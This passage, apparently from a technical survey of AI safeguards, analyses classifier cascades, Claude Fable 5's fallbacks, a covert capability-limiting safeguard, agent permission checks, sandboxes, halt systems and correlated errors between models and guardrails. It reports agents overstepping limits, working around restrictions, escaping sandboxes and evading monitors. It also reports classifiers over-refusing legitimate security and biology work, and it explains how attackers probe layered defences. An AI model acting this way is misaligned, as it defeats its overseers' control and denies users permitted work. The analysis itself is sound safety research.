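The reduction in compute is the clearest result. Robustness probably improved too, but this is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old design, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable about one time in four. For the three newer designs combined, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, the figure is about one in twenty. These calculations assume that each discovery is independent, although one talented tester can find several.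 They also don't account for changes in the questions and payments between rounds.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That is correct against the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it, which its designers evidently accepted in exchange for less computation.

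### Other companies' cascades

OpenAI also uses a cascade against misuse. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation is related to biology. If it is, a second check that uses more compute follows. Anthropic's first stage is meant to detect the attack itself. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intentions, so OpenAI's first stage may be harder to mislead with an innocent-sounding reason for a question. But it also passes on harmless conversations, such as biology homework, which gives the second stage more to check, and a prompt that hides its subject could still get past both stages.

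Google has investigated probes for its own models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Ranking the companies by their error rates would not mean much, because each company decides what counts as harmful, counts refusals among its own users and chooses its own attackers. Even within Anthropic, two versions of the same basic design had refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.073%, a fivefold difference.

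### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards in place, while a small group of vetted organisations received Claude Mythos 5 without some of them. Anthropic had withheld an earlier model of this class from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the decision to release Fable 5 depended heavily on its safeguards.

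According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the hacking safeguard follows the January design, in which a probe screens all traffic and a classifier helps judge what the probe flags. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they set up a fallback themselves.

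The fallback makes a false positive much less annoying, because the user still gets a decent answer. It resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller takes over from a more capable one. Simplex engineers can sometimes prove when the switch has to happen, but here a classifier has to estimate it. The weaker model must also be safe enough for the requests it receives, so Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

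Anthropic used this freedom to make the classifiers very cautious. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had at least one fallback. This isn't directly comparable with the January system's 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, but the new classifiers fired far more often. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns.

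Testers had some success before the launch. In a public bounty, they made about 100,000 attempts, equivalent to perhaps 1,000 hours of work, to break similar safeguards around Opus 4.8. They found only two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

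The bounty's rules partly explain the difference. Unlike real attackers, participants could not automate their attacks through a direct connection or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The institute also warned that its times did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. Still, specialists had also beaten the two-stage system after it held up fairly well in a bounty, so a clean bounty record seems to be weak evidence that a system can withstand the best attackers.

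### The safety margin

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous requests normally score above 60, and a disguise can lower a score by 20. A threshold of 60 would miss many disguised requests. A threshold of 40 would catch them but also block every harmless request scoring between 40 and 60.

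Engineers could choose a safe margin for the robot in front of a wall because they knew the sensor's largest possible error. Nobody knows how far a jailbreak can lower a classifier's score, so a wider margin makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

In a later post on its hacking safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
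|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, apart from false positives |

The high-risk category is the hardest for any classifier because a security firm testing a bank's defences and a thief who wants to rob it may type the same request. Only the firm has the bank's permission, and a classifier can't tell that from the text. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, so Anthropic also runs programmes that give vetted professionals wider access.

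At launch, the margin for biology covered almost the whole subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to the weaker model on the day after the launch, though not two days later. Anthropic's reason was that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. That seems a reasonable choice for most users, who would otherwise have had only the weaker model for everything.

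### The hidden safeguard

At launch, Anthropic treated requests for help with building advanced language models differently. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer, but the safeguard would make its answers less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

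Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might not take similar precautions. In a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the company said it also kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build.

Researchers objected at once, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for research in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the limits would strengthen the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others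 who tried to do the same.

Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and changed the safeguard to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, like the others. This ended the secrecy but did not address Howard's complaint, which applies equally to visible restrictions.

The secrecy would also have made the guardrail harder to correct. Users can report a false positive if they see a notice, but without one they will probably blame the model for a mediocre answer. Researchers who measured Fable 5's abilities in this field would have got misleading results without knowing it. Although the safeguard was meant to affect only 3 requests in 10,000, anyone working on AI would have had to wonder whether it had caused each disappointing answer.

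### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

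Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It wrote that no developer can prevent all such jailbreaks, and that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but complained that the order gave no details of the security concern.

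If Anthropic's tests are right, what the Amazon researchers obtained was not dangerous in itself. The government may have worried instead that the same technique could unlock something worse. Anthropic replied that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, where most requests are harmless. Most public information about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back.

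The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. It blocks the technique from the report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This slightly inconveniences programmers in order to block something that Anthropic itself considered low-risk. The 99% figure applies only to that known technique and doesn't estimate how well the classifier will block new ones.

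Anthropic also began to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score, from 0 to 4, depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do scores 0 regardless of the other factors. In the draft's example, a jailbreak that revealed the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021 but scores 0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

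Measuring against existing tools is sensible because a guardrail can't protect information that is already public. But those tools include other companies' AI models, so the standard gets looser as those models improve. If each company may release whatever its competitors' models can already do, every release could rate as a small step on the scale while the total danger keeps growing.

### The August update

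On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now usually handles questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause a fallback, so the model remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

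Anthropic gives two examples of why the remaining line is hard to draw. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A description of either project could look like an attempt to make a weapon, and someone who was making one could use the same description as cover.

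An 85% fall in fallbacks could mean that the classifier better distinguishes harmless from dangerous requests, or just that Anthropic has made it less sensitive. The company attributes the fall to better distinctions and checked that the new classifier still "generally" fires on dangerous and dual-use research, but it published no miss rates for either version. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 5 of them for real attempts at misuse, the new one would cause 150, and the safety of the update would depend almost entirely on whether those 150 included the 5 real attempts.

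The safeguards remained broad in the autumn. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, and tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on security work. Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check files, search results and the chatbot's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when the model has written nothing, to make probing the classifiers more expensive. It does so only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but it still charges users whose harmless requests are blocked by mistake in those categories.

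### The cost to defenders

In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that refusals slow down defenders while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Analysts need to take malicious software apart and understand how attacks work, and a classifier can easily flag this work as planning an attack.

His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial language model, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run without such restrictions. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch at short notice, but Bianco points out that most organisations don't. He advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to have an alternative ready.

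How much a misuse guardrail protects the public depends on how much more capable the guarded model is than the best model without a guardrail. Bianco thinks freely available models have closed most of this gap. If so, the guardrail mainly burdens people who follow the rules. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If that is right, blocking attackers does a lot of good, but defenders also lose more when the classifier blocks them.

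Vetting users avoids part of this conflict, because it relies on information that a classifier can't get from the text. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply for wider access to its Opus models, and selected organisations can use Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards. Vetting helps a security team in an emergency only if the team applied beforehand.

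## Checks on the actions of software agents

A software agent is a language model inside a program that runs the model's output as commands, so the model can edit files, fetch web pages or start other programs. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and test software this way. When a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, a person still has to carry them out, but an agent can take dangerous actions directly.

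A software agent's command names an operation and the files it applies to, so a guardrail can check both before the command runs. This makes the guardrail's job easier, but the effects of a mistake may be permanent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company in which an agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. No attacker was involved in these incidents, and the model did more than the user had intended.

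Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the old reports", meaning three drafts in the project folder. The agent finds last year's reports on the company's shared drive and outputs the command

rm -r /shared/reports/2025

which deletes the folder and everything in it, without moving anything to a recycle bin. A permission rule, a classifier, isolation or a person could each stop this command, for quite different reasons.

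### Permission rules

A permission rule allows commands that match a pattern, forbids them or requires the user's approval. A rule against "rm" would protect the reports, but it would also stop the agent from deleting its own temporary files, so a better rule might allow "rm" only inside the project folder.

Users tend to write rules that are too broad because these reduce interruptions. Someone tired of approving small Python scripts may allow every command that begins with "python", but a Python script can also delete a folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

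Auto mode, the default for most subscribers since August 2026, sets these broad rules aside. Commands that only read files run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits through version control. Nearly everything else, including the command that deletes the reports, goes to a classifier.

### A classifier that checks for authorisation

The classifier is another language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and a policy that lists more than twenty kinds of action to block. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. If a user says "Clean up the old reports" and the agent tries to delete files from a shared drive, the classifier should block the deletion because the user didn't mention the drive. The agent then receives the reason and can look for a safer way or ask the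 user.

Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input, because an agent could otherwise get an action approved by writing that the user had already agreed to it. It also removes the results of earlier commands, such as the contents of web pages, where attackers may have planted instructions for the agent. Without those results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent read the folder's name in a list or made it up. In tests, the classifier caught more overeager actions without the explanations and results than with them. Removing the user's messages as well reduced the misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

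The classifier is a two-stage cascade. The first stage is told to lean towards blocking and answers yes or no, and the second writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless commands blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data thefts missed |
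|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. The 17% figure represents about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, and dangerous actions that nobody noticed may be harder to catch.

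In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed set of changes, as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The agent had already interpreted the same words too broadly. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this kind of joint failure, in which the same input, here a vague instruction, is hard for both layers.

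Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test of 128 ambiguous scenarios based on four tasks, such as cancelling a job or cleaning up files. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Another Claude model assigned most of the labels, with some human checking, and the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so 70.3% is not the miss rate for ordinary work. The result still suggests that the 17% miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users express themselves.

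Anthropic has since improved the classifier using some of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted into records of real coding sessions. Apollo held back other attacks for testing. The new version caught about half of the held-back attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

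Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions, but its results are less informative about the guardrail. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without a guardrail, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The comparison is more useful for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of that review shortly afterwards.

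### Isolation

Isolation limits what a command can reach, usually by running it in a sandbox, an environment that contains only the files, programs and network connections its operator has put there. If the sandbox holds the project folder but has no connection to the shared drive, a command that targets a folder on the shared drive fails because that folder doesn't exist in the sandbox. Among these checks, isolation is the closest to a hardware interlock because the command fails regardless of what the user meant or how the classifier labeled it.

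A sandbox can still fail if it is set up wrongly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that models had made use of various misconfigurations in its sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. If the project folder holds the only copies of three drafts, the agent can still delete the wrong one, and only a backup will help.

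The main drawback of a sandbox is inconvenience. Someone has to change the sandbox each time the agent needs something new, and some tasks, such as tidying a shared drive, require the access that the sandbox removes.

### Approval fatigue

If a user says "the old reports" and means three drafts, the user knows this, but neither the agent nor the classifier can be sure of it. A person's approval should therefore be an excellent check, as long as the person reads the command. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

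Users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in an earlier count. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently pay more attention when a question is less routine.

Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. It then compared each tester's decision with the classifier's decision on the same command. The published counts are enough to work out how often each combination of decisions occurred.

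| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, people caught only 6, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Asking a person about every command as well as running the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

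There are good reasons to doubt that the gap between human reviewers and the classifier is always so large. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak when consent is unclear. These reasons explain less well why people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

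Auto mode asks a person for help less often, after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This seems right, because someone who sees two requests a day may actually read them.

### Time-outs and halts

Any of these checks can fail to return a decision in time, because the classifier's server is overloaded, for example, or the user is asleep. The check then has to fail closed, meaning that it blocks the action. Deleting old reports can nearly always wait until morning, but deleted reports may be impossible to restore. When Claude Code reaches its limit on blocked actions and has no user to ask, it ends the process.

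A company that trains agents also needs a way to stop a job that is already going wrong. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an alert at OpenAI failed to trigger the expected stop. OpenAI has since built a central system, described in its *Control Room*, that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room works. Another model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If the monitoring system detects a serious problem, it sends the training job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. That software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which causes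 a delay of up to 35 seconds that OpenAI is trying to shorten. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all requests from the jobs it covers fail until it is working again.

A 35-second delay in halting is short compared with a training job, but a deletion can finish in that time. An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more after the halt order, and stopping the model's output doesn't necessarily cancel a command already running. A halt system can cut short a long series of bad actions, but an irreversible action needs a check before it runs. Anthropic built such a check for its test environments. When its classifier flags an attempt to escape, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

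### Covering every route

A blocked agent may try another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, some on US government agency websites, in most of which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

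According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI found that its earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but a newer internal model kept probing. The same persistence made the model useful, since it could work for long periods on hard mathematics. OpenAI later replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitor in place. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, several of the model's commands had hung, and it responded with a command to kill every process it had permission to kill.

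Coding agents occasionally evade monitoring in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some agents merged changes into the main version of a program without authorisation.

A guardrail that blocks only some of the ways to take an action is much weaker when the agent can retry. Suppose an agent could delete a set of reports in ten ways and a guardrail blocks nine of those ways. An agent that picks one way at random and gives up when blocked succeeds 10% of the time. If it tries up to three different ways, it succeeds 30% of the time, and if nothing limits its attempts, it always succeeds eventually.

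The independent test of auto mode found a gap of this kind. Machine Heart reports that the agent made many risky changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Going by the published rates, 51 of the 142 dangerous actions bypassed the classifier this way, so a better classifier would not have stopped them.

Developers can add the missing routes one by one. Auto mode's classifier already checks the contents of scripts before they run, and the instructions that one agent gives another. But it is usually safer to put the check where all the routes meet, because no classifier can predict what every possible script will do. If the agent's account can only read the shared drive, the deletion fails whether the request comes from "rm", a Python script or a second agent.

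OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a policy of training its most advanced models without live internet access, so that no monitor has to decide which connections are harmless. Removing the connection completely is difficult. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, OpenAI reports that it had its strongest models attack the isolation, and that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Engineers listing such routes will mostly list the ones they already know, so tests like this are probably the best way to find the others.

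## Measuring whether a model and its guardrail err together

A guardrail helps only when the model it guards fails. If a chatbot would refuse a dangerous request by itself, it doesn't matter whether the filter in front of it would also block the request. But developers usually test a filter on a general collection of harmful requests, most of which the chatbot would refuse. The filter's miss rate on that collection may be much lower than its miss rate on the harmful requests the chatbot would answer.

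How much a second layer helps depends on this difference, and researchers have only recently started to measure it. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still calls it a "key unanswered question" whether the layers around software agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

### The conditional miss rate

Suppose testers send 10,000 harmful requests to a chatbot with no guardrail, and it complies with 500 of them. A filter run on the same requests misses 800, or 8%. If the chatbot and the filter failed independently, the filter would miss 8% of the 500 requests the chatbot complied with, or 40, but in this example it misses 200 of them.

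| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot complies | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Chatbot refuses | 8,900 | 600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The conditional miss rate is the share of the model's failures that the guardrail misses, here 200 / 500 = 40%. The filter usefully cuts the number of successful requests from 500 to 200, but anyone relying on the 8% figure would have expected only 40 to succeed. The filter misses only 6.3% of the requests that the chatbot refuses anyway.

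Multiplying failure rates can produce very reassuring numbers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several safety techniques have a one in ten billion chance of all failing, if their failures are independent.

Many studies report the correlation between two layers' errors instead of a conditional miss rate. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the layers always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to convert it into joint failures. If the layers fail at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, then

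chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the chatbot example, r is only about 0.27, but it raises the number of joint failures from 40 to 200. When both layers fail rarely, p₁p₂ is tiny, so even a weak correlation can account for most of the joint failures.

Measuring a conditional miss rate requires many model failures. If testers find only 20 and the filter misses 8 of them, their estimate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. A chatbot that complies with 5% of harmful requests produces 20 failures in about 400 requests. At a compliance rate of 0.01%, it takes about 200,000 requests to produce that many, so it is harder to measure what a guardrail adds to a better model.

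The result also applies only to the model and guardrail that the testers measured together. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests language models that act as operators in safety-critical control rooms. In one setting, the same set of guardrails lowered the success rate of attacks by 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. One possible reason is that the guardrails respond to structured output, such as a request for an action, while more of Haiku's harmful output was ordinary prose. This would explain why the guardrails helped Haiku less, but not why more attacks succeeded with them.

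### Shared mistakes among language models

Many guardrails are language models, so it matters whether different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies.

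The random baseline is probably too low. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two unrelated people would also agree on them more often than chance. The figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models err together. But they matter for a guardrail that checks answers, because a checker that would have chosen the same wrong answer will approve it. This is why, when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself.

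A model's brand is a poor guide to its mistakes. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Anyone who chose one to check the other for variety would have gained almost nothing.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a score that corrects for accuracy:

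score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. The researchers' version of the score also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

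They then had nine models judge other models' written answers to exam questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But Llama did better on the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

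Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones had more mistakes in common, even across developers. If that trend continues, language models will become less useful as checks on each other as they improve. These models date from early 2025 or before, but newer work has found large overlaps too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same 1,000 items. With independent errors, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

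n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on judging whether claims were true, and trained linear probes to make the same judgment from each model's activations. When they paired probes from two models, the less accurate probe disagreed with only 39% to 43% of the better one's errors, depending on the type of probe. The rest went undetected, a conditional miss rate of about 60%. The probes' error rates averaged around 20%, so if their errors had been independent, far fewer would have gone undetected.

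Calculating these figures requires an answer key, which developers rarely have for live traffic. The researchers therefore also tested pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, both have accepted a false one, and a tester can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The number of pairs where this happens is a minimum for the number of errors the models share.

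If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the test detects those 6. In the other 4, at least one model is consistent, so the test can't distinguish the shared error from a correct agreement. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on in their written answers was false, and the test could prove only 2% to 11%. The test is useful as a warning sign, but a low count may just mean that the models are consistently wrong.

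### Causes of joint failure

A guardrail is likely to have the same gaps as the model it guards if both are built on the same base model. On the leaderboard with 71 models, Llama 3.1 70B and a later Llama model that also accepts images gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that the later model is based on the earlier one. If the earlier model had learned a false claim about a drug and repeated it in an answer, the later model, used as a guardrail, would probably approve the answer.

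Two layers can also share labels. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained their probe on scores from a larger classifier, which had learned from examples based on the company's written rules. The separate classifier that works with the probe learned from examples of the same kind. If the rules wrongly described a dangerous procedure as harmless, both layers would learn to allow it, and a test that used the same labels would count the mistake as a correct decision.

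The layers may also depend on the same input. Suppose a patient tells a medical chatbot "I can't take penicillin", and the speech recogniser writes "I can take penicillin". The chatbot recommends penicillin, and a guardrail that checks the recommendation against the transcript finds nothing wrong. A better guardrail model would make the same mistake unless it had the recording or the patient's records.

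Finally, a hazard may be missing from the specifications of both layers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free up disk space on a database system. It deletes the contents of a folder called "backups/active" because it takes "active" to mean backups in progress, but the folder holds the only working restore points. The agent has permission to delete files there, and no rule forbids it, because nobody who wrote the rules thought of this folder. Ariane 5 was lost in a similar way, after its engineers left the new trajectory out of the specification for both units.

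Even layers that share none of these things can fail together if some inputs are hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for ordinary programs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this with seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older open language model. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests succeeded. One safeguard, a separate guard model, blocked nearly everything. Among the other six, the average correlation between failures was 0.585. It fell by 71%, to 0.171, when they adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the model with no safeguards. On a model that refuses more readily, this difficulty explained about a third of the correlation.

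If the model and its guardrail err together mainly because some requests are difficult, replacing one safeguard with another may not help much, because the new one may fail on the same requests. Making the model refuse those requests would be a more direct remedy.

### When someone chooses the input

All the calculations so far assume inputs arrive at some natural rate, but an attacker looks for inputs where both layers are weak. In the chatbot example, 200 of the 10,000 harmful requests get past both layers, so a request picked at random has a 2% chance of succeeding. Someone who tries 50 different requests has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse and share it. That request may succeed close to 100% of the time, so the 2% average no longer applies.

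If the model and guardrail failed independently, this search would be harder but still possible. With 40 joint failures instead of 200, the attacker would need about 250 random attempts on average instead of 50. Real attackers learn from each attempt, so they may need far fewer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one of their probes blocked 89% of harmful requests in their original wording but none of the 100 versions adapted by an automated attack. The guard model reduced that attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. But a different attack, with about a thirtieth of the computing budget, succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, so its protection also depended on the attacker.

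Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, argue that probes have an advantage here because an outside attacker can't see a model's activations. This is true of outsiders, but Alotaibi and Ahmed assumed an attacker who knows the defence and can check whether the probe would block each attempt. Their result doesn't rule out that a probe works well against outsiders, but it shows that good results on ordinary harmful requests don't guarantee good results against such an attacker. Khatri and colleagues excluded the adversarial prompts in one of their test collections.

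Testing safeguards separately can also make the combined system look safer than it is. With the guard model removed, 47% of the harmful requests beat all six remaining safeguards when each was tested on its own. If only those requests could get through the combined system, it would also have let through 47%, but 57% got through when the researchers attacked all six together. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points that the separate tests predicted.

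Luck in the separate tests probably explains much of the gap, because an attack that involves chance succeeds on somewhat different requests each time. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to reduce the attack's success from 74% to 67%. Attacking the complete system avoids this error, though the result still applies only to the attacks the testers tried.

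### Different developers, data, signals and tasks

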